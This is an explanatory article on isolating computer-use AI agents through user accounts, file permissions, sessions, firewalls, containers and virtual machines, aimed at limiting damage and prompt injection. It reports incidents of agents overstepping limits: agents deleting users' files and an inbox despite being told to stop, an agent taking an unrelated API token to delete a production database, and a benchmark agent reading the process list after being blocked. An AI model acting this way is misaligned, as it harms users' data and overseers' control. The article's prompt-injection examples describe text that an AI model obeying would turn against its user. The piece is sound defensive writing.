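# Running computer-use agents as the user, under a separate account, or in a virtual machine

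## What decides what an agent can reach on a computer?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer through its graphical interface, by reading the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. It can fill in a web form or copy figures from an invoice into a spreadsheet, but it can also delete the spreadsheet or email the invoice to a stranger. How much it can damage or leak depends on the user account it runs under and the machine it runs on. Both limits come from ordinary operating-system design, most of it decades older than the agents.

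Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer guide to this feature of its Claude models, describes the loop in which the agent works. An ordinary program passes the model a request, such as saving a picture of a cat to the desktop. The model returns an action, such as a left click at a given point on the screen. The program performs the click and sends back a screenshot, which the model uses to choose the next action. The loop ends when the model returns a response without an action or the program reaches its limit on the number of rounds. The model never connects to the computer directly and has no account on it, so what the agent can reach depends on the permissions of the program that does the clicking and of the programs it clicks on.

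### Principals and inherited identity

A principal is an identity to which an operating system or an online service grants permissions and attributes actions. Microsoft's *Security principals* applies the term to anything Windows can authenticate, including user accounts, computer accounts, and the processes (running programs) that work under them. Microsoft's Windows 2000 documentation states that, strictly speaking, the security system cannot distinguish a logged-in user from a running process.

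A program normally takes its identity from whoever started it. When someone logs on to Windows, the system checks the password and produces an access token, a record of the account's security identifier (SID, a unique code), its groups' SIDs and its privileges. Every process run on that person's behalf has a copy of the token, as Microsoft explains in its reference on tokens. Linux and other Unix systems do much the same with a number, the user ID. A new process inherits copies of the IDs of the process that started it, according to the Linux manual page *credentials(7)*.

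Suppose a user, Maria, opens an agent from her own desktop. The kernel, the core of the operating system that enforces permissions, applies Maria's permissions to the agent, the browser it opens, and any script it downloads and runs.

### How the system decides on one file

Suppose Maria has user ID 1000 and keeps her tax return in `/home/maria/taxes.ods`. This time the agent runs under its own account, `agent`, with user ID 1001. It opens a spreadsheet program, which tries to read the tax return.

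Linux first checks the path to the file. According to the manual page *path_resolution(7)*, the process needs search permission on every folder in the path, here the root folder, `/home` and `/home/maria`. If only Maria has search permission on her home folder, the request fails there with "Permission denied", and Linux doesn't check the permissions on the file itself.

If the folder does let others through, the kernel turns to the file's permission list. Maria's might look like this, where `r` stands for read, `w` for write and a dash for a missing permission:

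```
user::rw-
user:agent:r--
group::---
mask::r--
other::---
```

Gruenbacher (2002), in *acl(5)*, gives the algorithm, and for this file it runs as follows.

1. The kernel compares the process's user ID with the owner's. The process has 1001 and the owner is 1000, so the first line does not apply.
2. It looks for a line that names user 1001, and finds one. That line allows reading, and so does the mask, which caps what named users and groups can get. The program may read the file.
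3. Had there been no such line, the kernel would have tried the group entries and then the line for everyone else, which allows nothing here.

A request to write would fail at the second step, and the kernel would not check later lines for one that allows it. If the same spreadsheet program runs under Maria's account, only its user ID changes, but it now matches the first line and can both read and write. The Unix superuser (user ID 0) bypasses these checks altogether, so an agent account with administrator rights is separate mostly in name.

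Windows compares SIDs instead of user IDs and checks its list a little differently. According to Microsoft's *How AccessCheck Works*, Windows reads the entries in order until one denies a requested right to a SID in the token, or until the entries read so far have together allowed every requested right. If the list runs out first, Windows denies access. In Microsoft's example, the first entry denies access to one user, so Windows refuses that user's program without reading further. That entry doesn't apply to a second user, whose program gets write access from the second entry and read and execute access from the third. If the entries were in another order, the first user might have been given access. A file with no permission list is open to everybody.

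### When the instruction comes from a stranger

Neither check depends on who decided to open the file. Maria may have wanted it opened, the model may have opened it by mistake, or the model may have been following text on a web page. The last case is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly follows text in a page, file or message as an instruction. Anthropic warns developers that Claude will sometimes follow commands it finds on web pages or inside images even when they conflict with the user's request. The company has trained the model to resist and runs classifiers over the screenshots, but it still advises keeping the agent away from sensitive data and actions.

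David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in a CV to approve them for interview, and the system follows it. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers fixed it by keeping commands and data strictly apart. A language model can't separate them this way, because it takes in both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this weakness, and recommends limits on the system's actions that do not depend on the model. On this view, the worst case to plan for is an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools. A computer-use agent's tools are a mouse and keyboard, so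 this would be roughly like a stranger using the computer under whichever account the agent is logged in to.

The agent's own software can add checks, but these have a poor record. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents, which type commands rather than click, and found that by default whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority. In experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, a write that the agent's file tool refused succeeded through the command shell. (The title's comparison to the processor's most privileged mode is loose, since a program running as Maria still cannot open another user's private files.) In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four open-source assistants that run on the user's machine. All four enforced file access at the same privilege level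 at which they processed incoming text, so an attacker who gains control of the text handling can bypass the file checks. Checks based on a user ID or SID are harder to bypass because the kernel performs them outside the agent's process.

### Sessions, containers and virtual machines

File permissions cover only part of what an agent can reach, because a computer-use agent gets most of its information from the screen. A session is a logged-in environment with its own desktop, windows, clipboard and input. Windows uses an object called a window station to provide this environment. Microsoft's *Window Stations* explains that a window station contains a clipboard and one or more desktops, and that the interactive one also has the keyboard, mouse and display. Microsoft's *Desktops* adds that programs can send window messages only to other programs on the same desktop. These messages tell a window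 about a click or a keystroke.

An agent with a separate account can still share the user's desktop session. If the agent's program runs under user ID 1001 but takes screenshots of Maria's desktop, they show her tax return whenever she has it open, even if the file's permissions deny that account access. And when the agent clicks inside Maria's spreadsheet window, the program that saves the change runs under her account.

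Containers and virtual machines also limit what an agent running inside them can reach. A container is a restricted environment for programs that usually shares the kernel of its host, the physical computer and operating system it runs on. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. One definition in *Virtual Machine (VM)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, includes the virtual hardware, the "guest" operating system and its applications. Software called a hypervisor keeps the guest and host apart. NIST's *hypervisor* entry says that it manages the guests and controls the flow of instructions between them and the physical hardware.

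A virtual machine runs the same file check, but with its own accounts and its own disk. An agent there may have user ID 1000, or even administrator rights, and still be unable to open `/home/maria/taxes.ods`, because the file doesn't exist there unless someone has copied or shared it. To reach the original, the agent would have to get through the hypervisor or find a connection that the owner left open.

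A container can also hide the host's files, but its programs still use the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel puts everything on the machine at risk. Microsoft's *Containers vs. virtual machines* therefore rates the virtual machine as the stronger security boundary, and mentions a hybrid that runs each container inside a lightweight virtual machine. Anthropic's reference setup for computer use is a container with a virtual display and a small Linux desktop that the agent views and clicks on.

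### Local identity and service identity

All of these boundaries concern what might be called local identity, the account that determines which files and programs the agent can use on a particular machine. Maria's bank recognises her by a service identity, the account under which a website or online service recognises whoever is acting, rather than by her local user ID, 1000. Once she has signed in, the site usually leaves a small token in her browser and treats later requests that carry it as coming from her. Whoever operates the browser then acts as Maria at the bank, regardless of the computer or local account they are using.

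An agent often needs both kinds of identity, and they come from different places. Pirch and colleagues list the user's credentials for online services and the user's local files as separate requirements of the assistants they studied. Anthropic's guide describes the simplest way to supply a service identity, which is to write the username and password into the prompt. It also warns that working in applications with a login raises the risk of a bad outcome from prompt injection.

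An agent can have access to a person's online accounts without access to the files on her computer, or the reverse. Suppose an agent runs in a virtual machine with a browser signed in to Maria's mail. It cannot reach her files, but it can read ten years of her correspondence, including any tax return she once emailed to an accountant, and write to everyone she knows in her name. A working hypervisor doesn't prevent this, because it separates the guest from the host, and the mailbox is on the mail provider's server, which accepts the valid login. If an agent instead runs under Maria's own account on a computer where she has never signed in to any online service, it can delete all her documents there but cannot send email as her.

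### Separate accounts for software: Android and Polaris

Giving untrusted software its own user ID is an old idea. Unix user IDs were originally meant to separate people sharing a computer, and Android, the phone operating system, reuses them to separate apps. According to Android's *Application Sandbox*, the system assigns each app a unique user ID and runs it in its own process, so the ordinary Linux permission check stops one app from reading another's data. To escape the sandbox, an app would generally have to compromise the kernel.

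On Android, the user ID alone did not isolate apps well enough. Android 6.0 tightened the default permission code on newer apps' private folders from 751 to 700. Under the old setting, other apps could not list a folder's contents but could open a file inside if they knew its name and the file's own permissions were loose. Later versions restricted which requests an app may make of the kernel and added a second layer of rules for each app that the app cannot relax.

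On the desktop, Hewlett-Packard Laboratories tried the same approach in 2005 with Polaris, a package for Windows XP that started ordinary programs such as Excel under restricted accounts. When a user double-clicked a spreadsheet, Polaris copied the file into a folder that the restricted account could reach, started a process to keep the copy and the original in sync, and launched Excel there. If the user chose File Open, Polaris showed its own file dialog, run by a process with access to all the user's files, and gave Excel only the file the user picked. A virus in the spreadsheet could damage that document and little else. Users could also run two browsers under separate local accounts, one for the company's internal sites and one for the internet. This separated the service identities held in each browser, so a hostile page in the internet browser could not get at passwords saved in the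 other.

About 25 people at Hewlett-Packard and some outsiders used the early version, and several reported that viruses had run without doing harm beyond the restricted account. These reports are encouraging but anecdotal. Restricted programs still shared the user's desktop, however, and Windows at the time let any program send input events to any window on the same desktop, which gave a virus a way around the account boundary. Closing that gap broke copying and pasting of text until the developers found a workaround. The trial version also didn't restrict network access, so a virus could still send the open document to anyone.

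A computer-use agent can now run in four main ways. It can work under the user's own account or under a separate account on the same computer. On Windows, it can also run in an agent workspace, a built-in feature that gives it a separate session and an agent account (an operating-system account created for an agent). Or it can have a whole computer to itself, either a virtual machine on the user's hardware or a rented machine in the cloud.

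## What can an agent do when it runs as the user?

When Maria starts an agent from her desktop, it can do nearly everything she can do there. It needs no password for most of this, because she has already logged in to the computer and to many of the websites she uses. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer agents that work this way, and each adds its own restrictions.

### What the agent inherits

With Maria's permissions, the agent can read, change or delete any file that she can, including files unrelated to the task and files on a second disk, a USB stick or a network folder. In late 2025, Google's coding tool Antigravity wiped a user's D: drive while helping him write a program to sort photos, according to a report from The Register in the AI Incident Database.

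An agent that uses Maria's everyday browser can also reach her online accounts, because she is already signed in to her mail and her bank. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the guide to this feature of the Codex app, advises users to review the agent's actions on websites as if they were taking them themselves. According to Anthropic's *Desktop application*, the company's Chrome extension shares the browser's logins, while the browser built into its desktop app starts with a clean profile with no saved logins. The clean profile keeps the agent out of Maria's online accounts even though the agent still runs under her local account.

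Saved passwords and keys can give the agent access to services that nobody mentioned in the task. A browser set to fill in saved passwords will do it for whoever is using it. Programmers often keep API tokens, which let a program use an online service without a password, in ordinary files that any program running under their account can read.

The agent can also see what Maria has open. Screenshots capture visible windows, and on a Mac an agent can also use Apple's interface for screen readers. MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* describes how Codex uses this interface to read a window's full contents and structure. The agent and Maria also share a clipboard, so if she has just copied a password, the agent may be able to paste it. In a shared session, a program may also be able to send false input to the user's windows or imitate a window that the user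 trusts. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) gives both risks as reasons for a separate session.

### Claude's computer use on a Mac

Anthropic's reference setup for developers puts computer use in a container, but its consumer product works on the customer's real desktop. In Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, the help page for its office-work agent, the company states that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications". (A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach.)

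Claude's computer-use feature is off until the user turns it on. On a Mac, the user must then grant two system permissions. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* explains that Accessibility lets Claude click, type and scroll, and Screen Recording lets it see the screen. Neither permission is limited to particular apps.

Anthropic's own software adds a narrower check. The first time Claude needs an app in a conversation, a prompt shows the user which app Claude would control and any extra permission it needs, such as access to the clipboard. The user can allow the app for that conversation or refuse. What Claude may then do depends on the kind of app, and the user can't change these limits.

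| App | What Claude may do once the user approves | Extra warning in the prompt |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Browsers and trading platforms | See the app in screenshots | None |
| Terminals and programming editors | Click and scroll, but not type | Equivalent to shell access |
| Finder, the Mac's file manager | Click, type and drag | Can read or write any file |
| System Settings | Click, type and drag | Can change system settings |
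| Most other apps | Click, type and drag | None |

The help page lists investment, trading and cryptocurrency apps as blocked by default, which is stricter than this table. Users of the desktop app can also list apps that Claude may never control.

These checks apply to individual apps, but one app can affect another. In Anthropic's example, Claude clicks a link in an email program, and the page may open in Chrome, which the user never approved. Anthropic can stop Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. Approving Finder gives Claude access to nearly all of Maria's files. The view-only rule for browsers doesn't keep Claude out of her online accounts either. It is meant to steer Claude towards the Chrome extension, which can click and type on signed-in pages.

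The checks also run inside Anthropic's program, under Maria's account. macOS has already given that program permission to click anywhere, so it would not stop a click on an app that Maria had refused. Pirch and colleagues found the same weakness in the assistants they examined. Anthropic also trains Claude to avoid risky actions such as transferring money or deleting files, but it tells users to block sensitive apps, such as those for banking, healthcare or government services, rather than rely on this training alone.

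Approval prompts are also limited because the user has to rely on a description of what the agent is about to do. In February 2026 a developer, Nick Davidov, asked Claude Cowork to tidy his wife's desktop. It asked to delete some temporary Microsoft Office files and he agreed, dev.ua reported. It then deleted a folder of family photos. According to a screenshot described by Futurism, Claude's script had run a delete command on a folder it wrongly treated as empty. Davidov got the photos back with Apple's help. A separate account would probably not have prevented this, because the agent needed permission to change those files to do the job. A backup, or a copy for the agent to work on, would have protected the photos.

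### OpenAI's Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can also operate ordinary desktop apps in the user's session. On a Mac, it needs the same two permissions as Claude and asks before using each app, although the user can choose "Always allow" to stop being asked. According to *Codex Computer Use on Windows* (Vaughan, 2026), the feature reached Windows on 29 May 2026.

OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic about terminals. Codex cannot control terminal apps or its own window through the screen, because it could use them to get around its security settings. It also cannot log in as an administrator or approve the Mac's security and privacy prompts. But Codex's restrictions on its own file edits and shell commands don't cover everything it does through other apps. If the user has approved a desktop program, Codex can use it to change things outside the project folder.

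OpenAI also offers a setting that lets Codex work after the Mac has locked. When someone sends a task from another device, Codex unlocks the Mac for a short time, covers every display, and locks it again if it detects keyboard or mouse input. These measures keep a passer-by from using the unlocked desktop, but the setting also lets the agent act as Maria while she is somewhere else.

### Why people accept the risk

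The main advantage of this arrangement is that the user's computer is already set up. On Windows, Claude's computer use is ready as soon as the user turns it on, and on a Mac it needs only the two permissions. The user doesn't have to create a second account or copy files across. Maria's programs already have their licences and settings, and she is already signed in to her websites. The agent can also use an internal company dashboard or an old specialist program that other software has no other way to connect to.

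Some tasks need the user's identity, as Microsoft engineers pointed out in an April 2026 design proposal, *Augmenting Delegated Tokens for AI Agent Identity in Teams*. An agent with its own company identity has its own permissions and log entries, but an agent identity outside the employee's organisation has no connection to the employee's calendar, mailbox or documents. Setting up an agent identity with its own mail and chat also took 10 to 15 minutes, a long wait for an agent that will run for five minutes. The engineers thought separate identities suited agents that work alone for days but not short tasks on a person's own data.

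Maria can also watch the agent work on her own screen and stop it. With Claude on a Mac, she can press Esc at any time. The software intercepts that key press, so a malicious page can't trick Claude into using it to dismiss a dialog. Watching is a real safeguard for slow work such as filling in a form, but it's of little use against an action that takes only a moment. It's also weaker when she is doing something else, and on recent versions of macOS the desktop app works in background windows by default to let her do that.

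### Three accidents

The agents in these accidents typed commands or called online services directly rather than clicking through a graphical interface. The operating system applies the same account permissions either way.

In July 2026, several developers reported that Codex, running OpenAI's new model GPT-5.6 Sol, had deleted their files. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Matt Shumer, a tech investor, lost almost all the files on his Mac. His screenshot showed a command that deletes files permanently instead of moving them to the Trash. Another developer, Joey Kudish, said that Codex finished his task correctly, then began a cleanup he hadn't asked for and deleted files from his home folder, though he had backups.

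On a Mac, the variable HOME holds the location of the user's home folder. According to Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), the model tried to point HOME to a temporary folder and then deleted the home folder by mistake. He said this happened most often when the user had turned on "full access" and was running Codex without its sandbox. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI said there had been a handful of cases and called them extremely rare, but accepted that they should not happen even in that mode. In August, Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reported a fix.

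A separate account would have greatly limited this damage. HOME would have pointed to the agent's own home folder, and the kernel would have refused to delete Shumer's files unless he had given the agent permission to change them. A virtual machine without shared folders would have protected them too. Codex's own sandbox might have been enough, since according to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), none of the reported deletions happened with it switched on. That evidence comes from a few public complaints, not from a test.

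People also turn sandboxes off for practical reasons. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user says they turned on full access because the sandboxed agent couldn't create files without running Python scripts. They then lost about 240 gigabytes from a D: drive.

The second accident destroyed data in an online account. PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, it was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes what happened. The agent was working in a test environment when it hit a login problem, so it searched for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the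 task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the hosting company, Railway, gave every such token power over the whole account. The agent used it to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups stored in the same volume.

PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup, and its customers had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Railway later restored the lost data from backups it kept elsewhere, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. Crane published the agent's "confession" that it had broken its safety rules. A model's explanation of its earlier actions is weak evidence of what caused them, but the deletion shows that the written rules did not stop the agent.

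A separate account or a virtual machine would have helped only if the file with the token had stayed outside it. If PocketOS had copied the whole project into either one, including the token, the agent could have sent the same request from there. A token that worked only for web addresses would have stopped the deletion under any of the four arrangements.

The third accident happened on a separate computer. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, set up a Mac Mini to run OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and gave it access to her email. Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* reported that the agent deleted her inbox despite her messages telling it to stop, though other reports differ on whether it deleted the whole inbox or a large part. Yue had told the agent to check with her before acting. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys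 to her emails* gives her explanation that the inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent lost the instruction to check with her.

The Mac Mini could protect the files on Yue's other computers, but not a mailbox that the agent was allowed to use. A separate account or a virtual machine would not have protected the mailbox either. Narrower access to it would have helped, such as permission to read and label messages but not delete them.

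### The logs name the user

If an agent running as Maria deletes a shared folder at her company, the file server's log records the deletion under her account, just as if she had done it herself. An investigator might be able to tell the difference from other evidence, such as the agent's own record of its actions, but the agent may also be able to change or delete that record.

The Microsoft proposal from April 2026 describes the same problem with online services. When an agent uses an employee's login, the audit log shows the employee's name and no sign of an AI. The company can't apply stricter rules to the agent without also applying them to the employee. Some teams at Microsoft had resorted to putting the agent's name at the start of its chat messages, which anyone can fake. Under the proposal, Entra, Microsoft's identity service, would add a signed label to the agent's login token, with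 a separate number for each session. The agent's software could not alter the label, and an administrator could cut off one session without locking out the employee.

Microsoft plans something similar for agents that run on the computer itself. *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding agent that stays in the user's session while Windows tags the agent's processes and access tokens. Entra is then meant to help companies tell the agent's actions from the user's.

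A tag improves the record but doesn't take away any access, so Microsoft combines it with containers and with filters on files and network connections. Tagging may also be harder for computer-use agents than for coding agents. If an agent starts a new program, Windows can tag that program. But if the agent clicks Save in a spreadsheet that Maria already had open, the program she started writes the file, and she may also be typing in it. A website outside Microsoft's systems will usually receive only Maria's ordinary login.

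In November 2026 Microsoft introduced controls that let administrators find about 60 kinds of agents on employees' Windows computers, including Claude Code and Codex, according to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026). A company can then restrict the agents it hasn't approved. Knowing that Maria has an agent installed doesn't show whether she or the agent deleted the folder. The record is clearer if the agent has its own account, because Windows can then log the agent's actions under a different name.

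## What does a separate user account on the same machine stop?

A separate account keeps an agent out of files the user has made private, but the agent can still use whatever the computer makes available to every account. Murray points out in *Private home directories for Ubuntu 21.04* (2021) that a Linux computer with one human user probably already has several other accounts, which system services created for themselves. An attacker who takes over one of those services gets only that service's permissions.

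### Setting up the account

Suppose Maria wants an agent to sort invoices on a laptop that runs Ubuntu, a version of Linux. She first creates an account for it:

```
sudo adduser agent
```

The new account gets its own user ID (1001 in the earlier example), its own group and a home folder at `/home/agent`. Maria leaves it out of the `sudo` group, whose members can act as the superuser. The agent therefore can't change system settings, install software for everyone or shut down Maria's programs.

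Next she closes her own home folder:

```
sudo chmod 700 /home/maria
```

The three digits set the permissions for the owner, the folder's group and everyone else. Each digit is the sum of the permissions granted, with 4 for reading, 2 for writing and, for a folder, 1 for searching. Mode 700 gives Maria all three permissions and gives the group and everyone else none. Because Linux requires search permission on every folder in a path, this command blocks their access to everything under `/home/maria`, even files whose own permissions would allow it.

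Ubuntu used to create home folders with mode 755, which let other accounts list their contents and open any file inside whose own permissions allowed it. Murray explains that the early developers had families and universities in mind, where people wanted to share files. Version 21.04 changed the default to 750, but only for new installations and newly created users, so an older account's home folder on an upgraded machine may still be open. On Ubuntu, 750 is enough to keep the agent out because the agent's account isn't in Maria's group. On a Mac, ordinary accounts usually share a group called `staff`, so 700 is safer.

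The agent now needs somewhere to work. Maria makes a folder outside her home and adds the agent to its permission list:

```
sudo mkdir /srv/invoices
sudo chown maria:maria /srv/invoices
chmod 700 /srv/invoices
setfacl -m u:agent:rwx /srv/invoices
setfacl -d -m u:maria:rwx,u:agent:rwx /srv/invoices
```

The folder's list then looks like this, where `x` on a folder means search:

```
user::rwx
user:agent:rwx
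group::---
mask::rwx
other::---
default:user::rwx
default:user:maria:rwx
default:user:agent:rwx
default:group::---
default:mask::rwx
default:other::---
```

The first five lines let Maria and the agent in and keep every other ordinary account out. According to *acl(5)*, any file that either of them later creates in the folder takes its access list from the lines that begin with `default`. Without those lines, Maria might be able to read a spreadsheet the agent made but not edit it, because the agent would own it.

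Two details can cause puzzling errors. Once a list has a mask, the middle digit of `chmod` changes the mask, so if Maria runs `chmod 700` on the folder again, she locks the agent out. A file she moves in from elsewhere keeps its old list, so she may have to add the agent to that list before it can open the file.

If the project has to stay inside her home folder, the agent also needs search permission on `/home/maria`. Murray gives a command that grants one named account both read and search permission on a home folder, but search permission alone is enough to reach the project. Even that lets the agent open any loosely protected file whose name it can guess, which is the gap Android closed when it moved from 751 to 700.

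Maria can now start the agent under its own account:

```
sudo -u agent -i
```

This opens a command line as `agent`, and every program she starts from it inherits user ID 1001. *Keeping secrets from Claude Code* uses the same method to protect `.env`, a file in which programmers often keep passwords and tokens. The file's owner sets it to mode 600, which lets only the owner read and write it, and runs Claude Code as a user called `claude`. Before giving the agent any work, Maria can test her setup by running `sudo -u agent cat /home/maria/taxes.ods`, which should fail with "Permission denied".

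The last step limits the network. Linux's firewall can filter outgoing traffic by account:

```
sudo iptables -A OUTPUT -m owner --uid-owner agent \
  -d 203.0.113.10 -p tcp --dport 443 -j ACCEPT
sudo iptables -A OUTPUT -m owner --uid-owner agent -j REJECT
```

Here `203.0.113.10` stands for the address of the company that runs the model. The first rule allows an encrypted connection to it, and the second refuses everything else. Maria needs a similar pair in `ip6tables` for newer IPv6 addresses. Debian's manual text for this feature, *libxt_owner.man*, explains that the firewall checks which user owns the socket, the connection point that a packet came from. Maria's browser therefore works as before, but if an invoice contains a hidden instruction to upload the folder to a stranger's website, the upload fails.

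This rule is too strict for many tasks. It blocks the lookup of website names, so Maria has to enter the model company's address by hand and update it when it changes. An agent that has to search the web or fill in online forms can't work under this rule. Maria would have to allow more addresses for such an agent, and it could then send her data to any allowed site that accepts text from visitors.

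The steps are much the same on a Mac, though the commands for permission lists and the firewall differ. Some free tools automate these steps. One, described in ecosyste.ms' *SandVault*, creates a limited Mac account for agents and adds Apple's `sandbox-exec`, which restricts individual programs.

### What still gets through

Closing the home folder doesn't protect files that Maria keeps elsewhere. The agent can read any of those files if the last digit of the file's mode allows reading and the folders above it are open. Such files are often on a second disk or in the shared folder for temporary files. Linux also normally lets every account list the running programs and the commands that started them, so while a command runs, the agent may be able to see a password that Maria typed as part of it.

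A separate account doesn't stop the agent from connecting to programs that accept connections from the same machine, and those programs may send it files it can't open itself. Suppose Maria runs a small web server to preview a site, and it serves her whole home folder. The kernel would block the agent from opening her tax return directly, but the agent can request it from the server, which can read the file because it runs as Maria. A database without a password can expose its data in the same way.

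The firewall rule above blocks this route because it also refuses connections to `localhost`, the address a computer uses to reach itself. Many setups leave `localhost` open because their own tools need it. OpenAI's *Permissions*, a guide to access rules for Codex, describes a stricter default that blocks `localhost` and private network addresses unless the user allows them. The guide has separate rules for Unix sockets, which connect programs on the same machine without a network address, and calls allowing all of them "a broad local escape hatch".

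Docker, a popular program for running containers, shows why. It normally runs as the superuser and accepts commands through a Unix socket. An agent with access to that socket can have Docker start a container that includes the laptop's entire disk, then read Maria's files from inside the container. The agent's traffic may also escape the network rule. According to Debian's manual, traffic that the computer forwards has no socket attached. A container's traffic is often forwarded, so a rule about user 1001 doesn't apply to it.

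Giving the agent access to Docker is one example of a more general mistake: giving it administrator rights because something didn't work. An agent that can't install a missing program will report an error, and the quickest fix is to add its account to the `sudo` group. The agent can then undo every step of the setup. (A rule that lets Maria switch to the agent's account without a password is harmless, because it works only in that direction.) Anthropic guards against one version of this mistake on Linux and macOS, where Claude Code won't start as the superuser if the user has turned off its approval prompts. The company also tells people who turn off the prompts to use a container, a virtual machine or its own sandbox software, and doesn't list a separate account alone as an option.

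A separate account doesn't protect the shared folder, because the agent is meant to be able to write there. Write access lets the agent delete or rename every file in the folder, including files it can't open, so Maria needs a backup. The agent can also add a harmful macro to a spreadsheet or a harmful line to a script. If Maria later opens the spreadsheet or runs the script, the code runs with her user ID, 1000, and can reach all her files. The account boundary still works as designed in this case, but it doesn't cover code that Maria runs herself.

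Finally, both accounts share the same kernel. If the kernel has a flaw that lets an ordinary program become the superuser, the agent can use it to bypass both the file permissions and the firewall. Installing security updates promptly reduces this risk.

### The agent needs its own desktop

The setup so far suits an agent that types commands. A computer-use agent also needs a screen, and `sudo` doesn't provide one.

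In *Claude Daemon 2*, Chang (2025) describes running Claude Code on a Mac under a separate account called `claude`. Chang wanted it to use a browser, but Chrome quit as soon as it started. The `sudo` command had changed the user ID but not the audit session, which is macOS's record of the login a program came from, so the session still pointed to Chang's own login. WindowServer, the part of macOS that draws windows, checks that record, and Chrome failed because the session didn't match the user ID. Screenshots worked, but they showed Chang's screen instead of the agent's.

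Linux desktops that use the older X11 display system have a similar trap. Maria can run a single command that lets the agent's account open windows on her screen. X11 hardly separates programs on the same screen, so the agent could then read what she types and send clicks to her windows.

Chang solved this by logging in to the `claude` account with its own desktop, using the Mac feature that lets several people stay logged in at once. A small program in that session accepts connections from Chang's ordinary desktop through a Unix socket, so the agent runs with the right user ID and in the right session. Set up this way, the agent opened a browser and added a dark mode to Chang's website. JLarky's *Running a Local Sandboxed macOS Desktop Using VNC and a Restricted User* proposes watching such an agent by opening the second desktop in a window through Screen Sharing, Apple's remote-control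 program, which here connects to the same Mac.

A second desktop keeps Maria's windows and clipboard away from the agent. It also starts without her open documents or logins, so people are tempted to connect the two sessions, and the connection can allow more access than they intend. Chang's socket has mode 666, which lets any account on the computer connect to it and run commands as `claude`. On a laptop with one owner this is a modest risk, but any service that an attacker takes over could reach the agent's files and logins. Chang also had to give the terminal program Full Disk Access, which lifts macOS's extra protection of private folders, because Claude Code otherwise failed when it tried to open shared folders in places such as Documents.

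Chang's connection carries commands from the user to the agent. If the agent has to work in a program already open on Maria's desktop, the connection must also send the contents of her windows to the agent and its clicks back to them. This gives the agent back part of the access that the separate account removed.

### How RecreationWorld hid a program that its agents had to use

*RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), a set of test environments published by researchers at Alibaba in September, uses separate user accounts inside each virtual machine to keep agents from protected material. Each agent gets a running program and has to write its own version by clicking through the original and then coding, and some agents run for as long as 20 hours. The agent must be able to see and operate the program but not read its code or the hidden tests used to grade the copy.

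On Ubuntu, the researchers put the original program and the tests in folders with mode 700 that belong to other accounts. The agent's account has no administrator rights and gets a workspace, the software it needs and read-only copies of approved sample files. The original program runs under another account, so the agent normally couldn't interact with it. The researchers therefore opened a bridge between the accounts that carries only AT-SPI, the Linux interface for screen readers. The agent can use it to find out which buttons and text the program displays, but not to open the program's files.

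On macOS, the account logged in to the desktop owns the protected folders, again with mode 700. The agent runs as a user called `devagent`, which has no desktop of its own. A separate control program takes the screenshots, reads the windows and passes the results to the agent.

The researchers also restricted the network. On Ubuntu, firewall rules tied to the agent's user ID allow connections to the model and to `localhost` and reject the rest. On macOS, the rules cover the whole machine and allow a few other kinds of traffic, including name lookups. Before each run, a test program running under the agent's identity checks that the protected folders are unreadable and the workspace is writable. If the test fails, the run doesn't count as a result for the model. The researchers acknowledge that an agent that gained superuser rights on Ubuntu could bypass the network rules.

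In one of the eleven runs examined in detail, the separate accounts didn't hide the list of running processes. An agent using the model GLM-5.2 had to copy a file manager called Sigma. When it tried to open the program's files, the system blocked it. It then looked at the process list and saw that Sigma had started helpers from WebKitGTK, a toolkit for showing web pages inside an application, so it learned how the original was built. The leak was small and helped the agent little, since its copy passed 3.6% of the automatic checks and 6.3% of the visual ones. But the same kind of list could reveal a password on Maria's laptop.

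The file permissions held in that run, which is useful evidence that a separate account can stop an agent that goes looking for forbidden files. However, the researchers were trying to prevent cheating in a test, not a determined attack. The bridge was also safe partly because the agents were supposed to see everything the original program displayed. If Maria opened the same bridge to her mail program, the agent could read every message on display, even though it couldn't open the folder where her mail is stored.

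### The sandbox users in Codex for Windows

OpenAI's Codex also creates separate accounts, for a different reason. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that before the company built this sandbox, Windows users had to either approve almost every command or let Codex do anything. OpenAI wanted Codex to read most files, write only in the project folder and stay off the internet unless the user agreed.

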